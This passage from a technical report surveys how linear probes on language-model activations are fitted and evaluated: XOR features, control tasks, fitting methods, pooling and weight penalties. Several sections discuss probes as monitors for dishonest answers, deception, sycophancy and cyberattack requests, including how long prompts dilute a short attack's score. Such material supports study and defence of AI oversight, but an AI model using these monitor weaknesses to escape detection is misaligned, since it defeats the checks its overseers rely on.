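Marks reran the test on 10,000 inputs. Each consisted of random text, a token that the model ranked either most likely or 100th most likely to come next, then "true" or "false", and finally "banana" or "shed". He saw this mainly as a check that scores far below 50% would not appear in a larger dataset. Even 10,000 examples are few for a linear probe with 5,121 parameters. A theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 implies that such a probe can fit about 99% of all possible labellings of 10,000 points, provided the points have no special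 alignment.

In the rerun, the probe did badly at detecting a basic feature, whether the second-to-last word was "true" or "false". An XOR test is hard to interpret when a probe detects one of the two features poorly. Marks thought a more thorough test should use features that depend on more than one word but that a probe can still detect clearly.

### Weaker results in other models

Another researcher tried to repeat the finding on an unnamed internal model, using 100,000 Amazon reviews that each began with "Alice" or "Bob". Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment each scored above 90%. The probe for their XOR reached at most 75%, depending on the layer. The researcher called the result preliminary and expressed low confidence in it.

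An OR probe would score 75% if both features were perfectly readable, but imperfect features lower that baseline. Suppose the name is perfectly readable and sentiment is readable with 90% accuracy. On "Bob" reviews, XOR is the same as positive sentiment, so the OR probe is right 90% of the time. On "Alice" reviews, it always answers yes and is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 70%. The reported 75% could therefore match the baseline or exceed it by a few points, so it may or may not reflect a weak XOR direction.

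This result may differ from Marks's for several reasons. The model was different, and reviews are longer and more varied than statements about cities. One commenter predicted that XORs would be readable mainly for a model's most salient features, which could include single words at the start of a text but not the sentiment of a long review. The fitting method may matter too, because a strong weight penalty could hide an XOR that needs large probe weights, as in Newgas's toy model.

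A test on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model with six layers, found even less. The XOR probe beat 75% only at the last layer, and only at one saved stage of training, after 16,000 steps. A single success in a search over layers and training stages is weak evidence. With 600 test examples, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If the true accuracy were 75% at each of 60 independent combinations of layer and training stage, the best would still score about 79% on average. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and measuring the accuracy on another avoids this bias.

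Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search also shows how much the search inflates the score. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) includes this check on a direction that separates true from false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. At the best layer, the direction had an AUC of 0.938. With shuffled labels, the average was 0.588 instead of the expected 0.5, and one shuffle in twenty gave more than 0.664. The real result is well above this range, but an AUC of 0.6 would have fallen within it.

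### Control tasks

Shuffling the weights removes what the network has learned. A control task keeps the trained network but gives the probe meaningless labels, to measure how much the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where they tested probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45, one for each part-of-speech tag, and the word kept its label wherever it appeared.

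Each word must keep the same random label throughout the control task, so that a probe can do well on new sentences by recognising words and memorising their labels. If every occurrence of a word had a new random label, all probes would score at chance on the test set, however flexible they were. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

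| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the probe with 1,000 neurons can memorise nearly all the random labels, so its accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo. The comparison can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but the second layer had the higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

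Later work questioned whether selectivity measures only the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task by returning the label each word had in the training data and guessing the most common label for new words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task fell substantially for all three probing methods when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. If accuracy depended only on the probe's capacity, it should not have changed, so it also depends on how clearly the activations identify each word.

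The XOR results suggest caution about treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* still does. A meaningless XOR is much like a control task, since it is an arbitrary labelling that depends only on the words in the input. Marks's probes read it almost as well as the basic features, so their selectivity against this control would be close to zero. But the same kind of probe failed on the shuffled network, so its capacity alone can't explain the score; the trained network also makes the label readable.

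*What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses two other controls. One replaces the activations with random ones and checks whether accuracy drops sharply. The other keeps only the first few principal components, so the probe has fewer weights. If accuracy barely changes with fewer components, the paper attributes it to the activations rather than the probe. In Marks's data, the first five components would keep both "Alice" and "not" but probably lose most of their XOR, which is visible only from about the sixth component. The XOR would fail this control because it is less salient, even though it comes from the network and not the probe.

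A baseline that doesn't use activations tests whether the probe finds more than the text shows on its surface. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) tests whether a linear probe can detect which of an AI agent's tool calls depend on earlier ones. The probe had an AUC of 0.869, but a classifier that used only the calls' positions, the tools' names and overlapping text reached 0.830. For the XOR of two words, a linear classifier that counts single words can't beat the 75% baseline, but one that also counts pairs of words can score 100%. A researcher should decide in advance which classifier is the fair comparison.

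### Later tests of boolean functions

Lee and Kondor tested five boolean functions in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They gave the models short texts stating whether each of three letters, A, B and C, was true or false, and fitted a linear probe for each letter. All three probes were perfect at every layer tested. Lee and Kondor then tried to compute each function from the three probe scores alone, first with a weighted sum, then with products of two scores, and finally with products of three.

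A weighted sum was enough for the AND of two letters, the AND of all three, and a majority vote. The XOR of two letters needed products of two scores, and the XOR of all three needed products of three. For the three-way XOR, the AUC was 0.42 to 0.48 with a weighted sum, at most 0.68 with products of two scores, and at least 0.999 with products of three. The results were the same at all six layers tested in each model.

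Lee and Kondor conclude that the required degree depends on the function, not on the layer. This holds for a classifier that receives only the three scores. Marks fitted his probes to the full activations, which could contain an XOR direction that none of the three scores measures, so the two results are compatible.

They also tested subject-verb agreement, which is the negation of an XOR because the subject and verb agree when both are singular or both are plural. Using 30 linear probes on each word, they compared a weighted sum of the probe scores with a classifier that adds to that sum one product of two weighted sums. Across three Pythia models, the weighted sum had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, and the classifier with the product had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96.

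Each subject and verb came from different sentences, so the network never processed them together and couldn't have produced an XOR direction. The weighted sum should therefore have had an AUC of 0.5 if the four combinations of singular and plural were equally common. Its AUC was probably 0.74 because they weren't. Lee and Kondor describe matching the number of positive and negative examples, but not the numbers of the four combinations. A classifier that adds up the evidence for "singular" ranks every singular pair above the mismatched pairs, and every plural pair below them. Its AUC is then the share of singular pairs among those that agree, so it would be 0.74 if 74% of the agreeing pairs were singular.

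The same approach works for a practical XOR. A chatbot makes a mistake if it complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the features "harmful request" and "refusal" should match. Lee and Kondor used a score for each feature to detect mismatches. A weighted sum of the scores had an AUC of 0.906, and adding their product raised it to 0.976. To detect a particular XOR, someone can therefore fit two ordinary probes and multiply their scores, even if the XOR itself is not linearly readable.

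*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) puts the boolean function in the text. It trains probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish true single statements from false ones, then tests them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". This measures whether the model computes the truth of a compound statement, not whether it combines unrelated features. The threshold for success on a topic is also low, an AUC above 0.5.

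*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses a design that can measure an XOR direction without fitting a classifier. Each fact appears in a true and a false form, both with and without a negation. Subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones gives a truth direction, calculated separately for statements with and without a negation. If activations were a plain sum of feature directions, the two truth directions would be identical. Any difference between them is the δ of the XOR formula, measured in all dimensions at once, and it points along the direction in which XOR is readable. The same subtraction would work on Marks's four groups of statements. Random variation would leave a small difference even without an XOR, so the researcher would have to compare the length of this difference with what shuffled labels give.

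## Choosing how to fit the probe

Two fitting methods can produce quite different directions from the same labelled activations, even when both probes classify nearly every example correctly. Marks fitted his XOR probes by logistic regression, while *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* subtracted one class's average activation from the other's. The subtraction estimates the vector that the network adds when the feature is present. Logistic regression finds weights that separate the two classes, and under superposition those weights usually point in a different direction from that vector.

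### Five formulas

The mean activation is μ₊ for positive examples and μ₋ for negative examples. The within-class covariance matrix Σ measures how much the activations vary in each direction among examples with the same label. The label y is 1 or 0, and the probe's score is s = w·a + c.

| Method | How it sets the weights w |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | w = μ₊ − μ₋ |
| Linear discriminant | w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) |
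| Least squares | Minimise the sum of (y − s)² |
| Logistic regression | Minimise the sum of −log σ(s) over positives and −log(1 − σ(s)) over negatives, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) |
| Support vector machine | Find the shortest w with s ≥ 1 on every positive and s ≤ −1 on every negative |

If features occur independently, every feature other than the target is equally common among positives and negatives. The other features' contributions to the two means cancel, so the difference of means is φ₁, the target's direction, apart from sampling error.

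The linear discriminant multiplies this difference by the inverse of Σ, which shifts the weights away from directions where the activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. This correction matters when a few very salient features overlap with the target. It does little when thousands of equally salient features are spread evenly over the space, because the activations then vary about equally in all directions.

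Least squares gives the same direction as the linear discriminant, with a different scale. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression does too, given unlimited data in which both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. If a plane can separate the classes perfectly and the fit has no weight penalty, logistic regression instead approaches the plane with the widest gap on either side, which is the support vector machine's solution. (Practical versions of the support vector machine tolerate some errors at a cost.)

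Inverting Σ takes a lot of data. For 4,096 activations it has over 8 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse at all when there are fewer examples than dimensions. A common remedy is to add a constant λ to each diagonal entry, which gives

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means.

### A nuisance feature at 60 degrees

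Marks and Tegmark illustrate the disagreement between methods with a sketch of a target feature and a second feature that overlaps with it but is unrelated to the label. The numbers below come from a constructed example of this kind, not from measurements of a network. The target's direction is (1, 0), the nuisance feature's direction is (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away, and the four combinations of the two features' values are equally common.

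| Features present | Activations | Reading with w = (1, 0) | Reading with w = (0.87, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| nuisance only | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0 |
| target only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.87 |
| both | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5 | 0.87 |

The positives average (1.25, 0.43) and the negatives (0.25, 0.43), so the difference of means is (1, 0), exactly the target's direction. The gap between the highest negative reading and the lowest positive reading is 0.5 along this direction. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches (0.87, −0.5), which is 30 degrees from the target and at right angles to the nuisance feature, and the gap there is 0.87. The support vector machine and least squares give the same direction as logistic regression, and the linear discriminant approaches it as λ shrinks towards zero.

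The wider gap helps once the activations contain noise. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.25 in both dimensions, the difference of means classifies 92.0% of inputs correctly, and the direction orthogonal to the nuisance feature classifies 95.8% correctly. The linear discriminant is now 23 degrees from the target, because a larger angle would lose too much of the signal, and it classifies 96.3% correctly.

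The probe that classifies better is less suitable for changing the network. Adding (1, 0) to the activations has the same effect as switching on the target feature. Raising the better classifier's reading by its full gap, along that probe's own direction, means adding (0.75, −0.43), which equals the target's direction minus half of the nuisance feature's. This would switch on the target but also subtract half of the unrelated nuisance feature.

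This advantage depends on the nuisance feature being equally common in both classes. If it is present in 75% of positives and 25% of negatives, the difference of means becomes (1.25, 0.43), which leans 19 degrees towards the nuisance feature. The widest-gap direction doesn't change, because it depends only on which combinations occur, not how often. To avoid this lean, researchers who use the difference of means often build matched pairs of texts that differ only in the target feature, so that whatever they share cancels.

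Multiplying a least-squares probe's weights by the covariance matrix of all the activations recovers the difference of means. In the example, this turns (0.87, −0.5) back into a multiple of (1, 0).

### Detecting a feature and steering with it

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. Marks and Tegmark compared probes for steering on two Llama-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They fitted truth probes to simple statements about cities or numbers, then shifted the activations along each probe's direction while the model judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They scaled each shift so that the probe would give the average false statement, once shifted, the same score as the average true one.

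The table shows the effect of the shift on false statements. A value of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model classified false statements as true with the same confidence as it did true statements.

| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
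| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The probes had similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, so accuracy would not have predicted the large differences in their effects on the 13B model. The advantage was much smaller on the 70B model, and it vanished when the shift was meant to make true statements look false, with effects of 0.96 to 1.02 for logistic regression and 0.89 to 1.03 for the difference of means.

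A large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to text unrelated to facts, labeled by whether the last token was likely or unlikely. The difference-of-means version had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model, although such probes were poor at telling true statements from false. They suspect the effect arose because true statements about Spanish words also tend to be more probable.

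Comparing two fixed directions doesn't show whether a direction between them would work better. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) varied λ to move from the linear discriminant to the difference of means. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Steering harder along any direction changes the output more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

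In every model and for both concepts, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. The same order appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, however, a direction partway along the range steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, so it may be due to their choice of texts rather than the method. These results are also for the formula with λ, and logistic regression may behave differently.

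AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts that Wu and colleagues released in 2025, provides similar evidence. According to Sadeghi and Becker, it showed that a trained probe and a difference of means can detect a concept equally well but have different effects when used for steering.

### When positives are rare

Most features are absent from most inputs, which makes some fitting methods perform badly. Suppose that 1% of inputs contain the target feature, and that a probe along its direction outputs 1 plus interference when the feature is present and only interference when it is absent. The interference has a variance of 0.05, about what 50 active features would cause in 1,000 dimensions. The figures in this example are calculated.

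Least squares scales the reading to make the average squared error as small as possible. With p for the share of positives and v for the variance of the interference, the scale is

p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + v) = 0.0099 / 0.0599 ≈ 0.165

An active feature with no interference then gets a value of 0.01 + 0.165 × 0.99, or about 0.17. The predictions stay low because an estimate near the average of 0.01 is nearly right for 99% of inputs. An active feature would need interference almost nine standard deviations above zero to pass a threshold of 0.5, so the probe misses practically every positive.

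Multiplying every reading by 0.165 and adding a constant doesn't change their order, so the AUC is still 0.999. A threshold of about 0.09 would lie midway between the two classes.

Logistic regression has a milder version of the problem. Because positives are rare, a probability of 0.5 corresponds to an unscaled reading of 0.73 instead of 0.5. Class weights that count errors on positives 99 times as much as errors on negatives put the cut-off on the reading at 0.5 for both methods. The table compares the results on 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are positive.

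| Fit | Positives found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 89 | 5 |
| Either method with class weights | 99 | 125 |

Logistic regression with class weights finds ten more positives than plain logistic regression, but it also produces 120 more false positives. Which is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and someone who knows that can set the threshold directly. Class weights don't change the direction that least squares finds if positives and negatives have the same covariance. If the covariances differ, the weights change Σ, which is an average over the two classes, and so change the direction.

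The difference of means doesn't depend on how common each class is, but it has no built-in threshold. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give the lack of a threshold as a reason for comparing probes by AUC (also written AUROC). Logistic regression centres its scores at zero and the difference of means doesn't, so comparing them at a fixed threshold would reflect their constant terms as much as their directions.

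AUC does not account for the base rate, however. Every fit in the table has the same AUC, including the one with more false alarms than correct detections. A second measure, the share of positives found when the probe flags 1% of negatives, is closer to how probes are used in practice, but it still allows 99 false alarms in this example.

### A handful of positive examples

Having few positive examples is a different problem from a low base rate because it makes the probe's direction noisier. With few positives, other features that happen to be active in them don't average out of their mean, μ₊. Extra negatives can reduce the noise only in the negative mean, μ₋, so for a difference-of-means probe, adding unlimited negatives to a balanced dataset helps about as much as doubling the dataset.

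In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions with 100 active, a probe fit on ten positives and ten negatives would have an AUC of about 0.69. Ten positives and unlimited negatives would raise it to 0.75, and knowing the feature's exact direction would raise it to 0.99.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, measured how much extra negative examples help. They had in mind a developer who has thousands of records of a model behaving well and only a few of it behaving badly. They trained probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negatives, and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340. They compared these unbalanced training sets with balanced ones and tested every probe on balanced data.

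The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUC.

| Task | Positives | Gain in AUC | Gain in positives found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

The AUC gains with few positives are close to the 0.06 in the calculation, though this may be partly coincidence because the five probes were of several types. The gains did not carry over well to spam text messages, where probes trained on emails with the extra negatives had recall 3 to 6 points lower than probes trained without them, at the same false-positive rate. Training that emphasizes the difference between spam and ordinary office email may not suit other kinds of messages.

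Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam from the real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped the five best probes about as much as doubling the real ones would have. Multiplying the positives by ten or twenty made performance worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Probes that compare each input with the class averages suffered most. The drop may be because near-copies of a few emails pull the positive average towards the quirks of those emails. Spam is an easy concept for these models, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge, and rare misbehaviour may be harder.

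### Autoencoder features as the probe's inputs

Another option when data is scarce is to train the probe on the outputs of a sparse autoencoder. People can label many of the directions that the autoencoder learns, so the probe might need less data to find the right one. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and recognising basketball players by name.

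For each task, one study fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 autoencoder outputs whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples. It then tested whether adding this method would help a researcher who already had five ordinary ones. For each task, the researcher would choose the method that did best on validation data, and only that method's score on separate test data would count. A new method therefore gets no credit for lucky wins on the test data, which a simple count of tasks won would include.

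With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues expected it to do better under difficult conditions. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. The autoencoder probes made no meaningful difference to the average at any setting. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, ordinary logistic regression did better than the autoencoder probes.

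In one of the failures, the selected inputs were readable but still misleading. The eight outputs selected for detecting the phrase "living room" included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant output raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024. The selection had relied on chance patterns in the training data, as an ordinary probe can.

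The result agrees with tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, in which autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes on synthetic data. The result covers the autoencoders available for two models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and better autoencoders could change it.

### One score from many tokens

A probe on a whole text also has to combine the scores of many tokens into one. It can use the last token's score, the average over all tokens, or the maximum. Attention pooling learns how much each token should count. It uses a second set of learned weights to compute a rating for each token, then averages the scores, weighting each by the exponential of its token's rating.

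Averaging token scores over a long prompt dilutes a short attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token attack gets one nine-thousandth of the weight. Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution, but every token is another chance for interference to push a score over the threshold. If this happened on one harmless token in a million, 59% of harmless prompts of that length would set off an alarm.

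Kramár, Engels and colleagues faced both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones took 22 times the resources, and then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The attention probes in the table first pass each token through a small neural network, so they are not linear.

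| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average of linear scores | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Trained with attention, then maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
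| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A probe's results on short prompts barely predict its results on long ones. Averaging the probe's scores within ten-token windows and then taking the maximum fixes most of the failures on long prompts, because a single noisy token can no longer trigger a false positive and the rest of the prompt can't dilute the score of an attack.

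Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimize a weighted sum of errors on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. Different weights could change the ranking of the methods.

On short texts, the best choice varies by task. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token worked better than the maximum for both of their concepts in all three models. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which covered environmental, social and governance topics, the last token was best for environmental topics and the maximum was best for the other two. Perhaps the environmental task was easy enough that the last token held the needed information, while the others depended on a few strong signals elsewhere in the text.

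Pooling can also affect steering. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), probes that averaged over tokens were less accurate than attention probes at recognising combinations of colour and shape, but their directions steered all three models better than those of attention probes fitted without extra regularisation. An attention probe can classify partly through its token ratings, which are not part of the direction that a researcher extracts from it.

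### Fitting a probe without labels

All these methods need labels, which are hard to get for a question such as whether a model believes a statement. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues (2023) introduced, replaces them with a consistency rule. It turns each question into a pair of texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". One of the two answers is right, so the probabilities that the probe gives them should add up to 1. For each pair, the method minimises

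(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

where p is the probe's output converted to a probability. The second part stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The final answer to a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would satisfy this rule perfectly, but it would answer yes to every question. To prevent that, the method subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts, as Marks did in his stricter XOR test.

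Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that other useless solutions remain. They added the word "banana" to both texts for half the questions and "shed" for the other half. In some runs, the resulting classifier identified which word they had added instead of the right answer.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, explained the result as an XOR. The probe output 1 when the text either contained "banana" or ended in "No", but not both.

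| Added word | p(x⁺), ending in "Yes" | p(x⁻), ending in "No" | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two probabilities add up to 1 in both rows and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. Subtracting the group averages doesn't help, because the XOR varies along a different direction and stays readable, as it did in Marks's test.

The solution Burns and colleagues want has the same form. For film reviews, it is the XOR of whether the review is positive and whether the text ends in "No". Any yes-or-no property of the question gives a probe with zero loss, provided its XOR with the appended answer is linearly readable. The loss doesn't distinguish between these properties, so the probe can learn a clean, salient distractor instead. Subtracting more to remove such XORs would also remove the intended one. Testing on a few labelled questions would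 at least show if the classifier had learned a different property.

Labels don't always prevent the confusion. If every training text contains "shed" and none contains "banana", the feature "the text contains 'true'" has the same labels as its XOR with "the text contains 'banana'". The difference of means would then be the sum of the two features' directions. If these are orthogonal, with length 1 for the basic feature and 0.5 for the XOR, adding "true" to a training text would raise the probe's reading by 1.25. In texts with "banana", it would raise the reading by only 0.75, because adding "true" turns the XOR off. The probe still works because the basic feature has the longer direction. Training on an equal mix of "shed" texts and "banana" texts would remove the XOR from the difference.

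### Which method for which purpose

To detect a labelled feature, most of these researchers start with logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Kantamneni and colleagues used it as the baseline for autoencoder probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* included a support vector machine among its methods because the hypothesis was that a plane separates true statements from false ones, and a support vector machine looks for the plane with the widest margin. A support vector machine's scores are not probabilities, and converting them requires fitting a curve from scores to probabilities.

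When a probe monitors a deployed model, its performance on unfamiliar inputs matters more. Kramár and colleagues found that changing how a probe processes and combines tokens cut the weighted error from 0.064 to 0.025, while choosing the best of 100 random starts typically cut it by only another 0.003. They also combined the probe with a separate language model that classified only the inputs for which the probe's result was uncertain. Sending about 8% of inputs to the language model gave a lower error than using either alone, though the estimates were uncertain. They do not claim that their windowed design is best everywhere, and found that plain attention probes do very well when the training data resemble the inputs in use.

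Researchers usually prefer the difference of means for steering, but the evidence conflicts. Bajwa and Poesio compared it with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same procedure for three behaviours. For deception and recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression worked better for detection and the difference of means worked better for steering, as earlier work suggested. For sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false claim, the results were reversed.

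Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal partly to the data. Every sycophantic reply in their training set agrees with the user, compared with 29% of the candid ones, so a difference of means must also contain a lot of plain agreement. Sycophancy in this dataset is also the AND of two other features, "the reply agrees" and "the claim is false", and the network may have no single direction for it that a researcher could add.

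## How weight penalties decide between directions that fit equally well

When two directions separate the training examples equally well, the choice between them depends on the weight penalty, which favours the probe with smaller weights. This matters most when the directions agree on every training example but disagree on later inputs. This can happen with a feature and its XOR with an unrelated feature.

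### A feature that never varies in training

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature a on examples that all lack another feature, b. The XOR of a and b then equals a on every training example. If the XOR is linearly readable, a probe along its direction classifies these examples just as well as a probe along a's direction. When b is present, the XOR is the opposite of a, so the XOR probe is always wrong, while the probe along a's direction is still always right.

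Marks raised this problem as a consequence of his finding that probes can read XORs in Llama-2-13B. He argued that logistic regression would add the two directions together rather than pick one. If they are orthogonal and equally salient, it gives them equal weight. When b is present, switching a on also switches the XOR off, so the two contributions cancel, the probe's output is the same with or without a, and accuracy falls to 50%. A sentiment probe trained only on film reviews would do no better than chance on product reviews, because "is about a film" never varied in training.

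Researchers usually balance their data so that no other feature correlates with the target, but this doesn't help here because a constant feature correlates with nothing. Marks concluded that finding a good direction would require training data that vary in every feature the model linearly represents. He also noted that real probes don't usually fail this way. They often work on new kinds of text and get gradually worse as the text becomes less like the training set.

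Shah replied that basic features are probably more salient than their XORs, which could keep the probe accurate when b changes in two ways. The probe might put nearly all its weight on a's direction, though he doubted this and said he didn't know what the theory predicts. Or it might mix the two directions, but a's larger contribution would outweigh the XOR's when b changes, so every answer would still be right, with slightly less confidence.

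They also disagreed about whether the problem was new. Shah saw an ordinary spurious correlation between a and the XOR. He compared it to agents in a grid world that learn to collect shields while monsters are almost always present, and keep collecting them after the monsters are gone. Marks agreed that the XOR problem could be described this way, but thought the number of possible confounders made a practical difference, because a researcher can balance the data for a few plausible ones but not for every boolean function of every feature. Shah expected the XORs not to be salient enough to matter much, so their main disagreement is about salience.

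### How much of the gap survives

A short calculation shows which of Shah's two possibilities applies. Suppose a's direction has length s, the XOR's direction has length t, and each lies along its own coordinate, with probe weights w₁ and w₂. Switching a on raises the reading by s·w₁ + t·w₂ in training, where b is absent, but by only s·w₁ − t·w₂ when b is present.

Suppose the fit finds the smallest weights that give a training gap of 1. The Lp norm measures their size as

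(|w₁|^p + |w₂|^p)^(1/p)

which is the L1 norm for p = 1 and the L2 norm for p = 2. As p grows without limit it approaches the L∞ norm, the largest absolute weight. At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one coordinate to the other while keeping the gap at 1 cannot reduce the norm. This requires w₁^(p−1) and w₂^(p−1) to be in the same ratio as s and t. With q = p/(p − 1), the contributions s·w₁ and t·w₂ are then in the ratio of s^q to t^q, and the fraction of the gap that survives when b changes is

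(s^q − t^q) / (s^q + t^q)

This formula and the figures in the table are the report's own calculation. They do not come from Marks or Shah, or from measurements of a network.

| Length of a's direction relative to the XOR's | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times | 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 4 times | 1 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The threshold stays midway between the readings for "present" and "absent", so without noise any positive fraction leaves every answer correct. A negative fraction would reverse every answer.

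The L2 column also applies to the difference of means and to logistic regression without a penalty, which approaches the widest-gap direction. Shah's second possibility therefore holds for the usual fitting methods, which put some weight on the XOR but produce a probe that still works if a is clearly more salient. L1 produces his first possibility, with no weight on the XOR. In this example, the strength of the penalty doesn't change the direction, because the training error depends only on the gap, and the smallest weights for any given gap point the same way.

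With noise, part of the gap may not be enough to classify inputs reliably. If s = 2, t = 1 and each direction has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the L2 probe is right on 98.7% of inputs like those in training and on 91.0% when b is present. A probe along a's direction alone is right on 97.7% in both cases. The L2 probe would therefore score one percentage point higher on validation examples from the same source as the training set.

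This limits what cross-validation can do. It repeatedly holds out part of the data, fits on the rest and keeps the penalty strength with the best held-out score. Researchers routinely use it or a single held-out set. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, tunes the L2 penalty of a logistic probe on separate development data. Both approaches guard against overfitting, but if b is constant in all the data, no held-out score can show whether the probe has also picked up the XOR of b and the target feature.

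Unequal salience also gives less protection when many features are constant in training. Suppose a hundred features are constant, and the direction for each one's XOR with a is a tenth as long as a's own direction. Under L2, each XOR contributes a hundredth as much to the gap as a does, so together they contribute as much as a. If ten of the hundred features change in the new data, 90% of the gap remains. If fifty change, half remains, and if all of them change, none remains. This would produce the gradual decline that Marks described, even though no single XOR is salient. The calculation assumes all the directions are orthogonal and ignores XORs of three or more features.

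In Marks's own data, the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was much less salient than the two features themselves. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) suggests one reason why training might produce such a difference. The paper is a theoretical analysis of a two-layer ReLU network that learns to output an XOR when a single input also partly predicts the label. The network learns the single input first, and exponentially fast. The stronger that input's correlation with the label, the more it hinders learning of the XOR. This supports the idea that networks learn simple features earlier in training. But the XOR in this model is the correct answer to the task, whereas Marks's XORs had no evident use, so the result doesn't show how salient accidental XORs should be.

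### When the features do not lie along the coordinates

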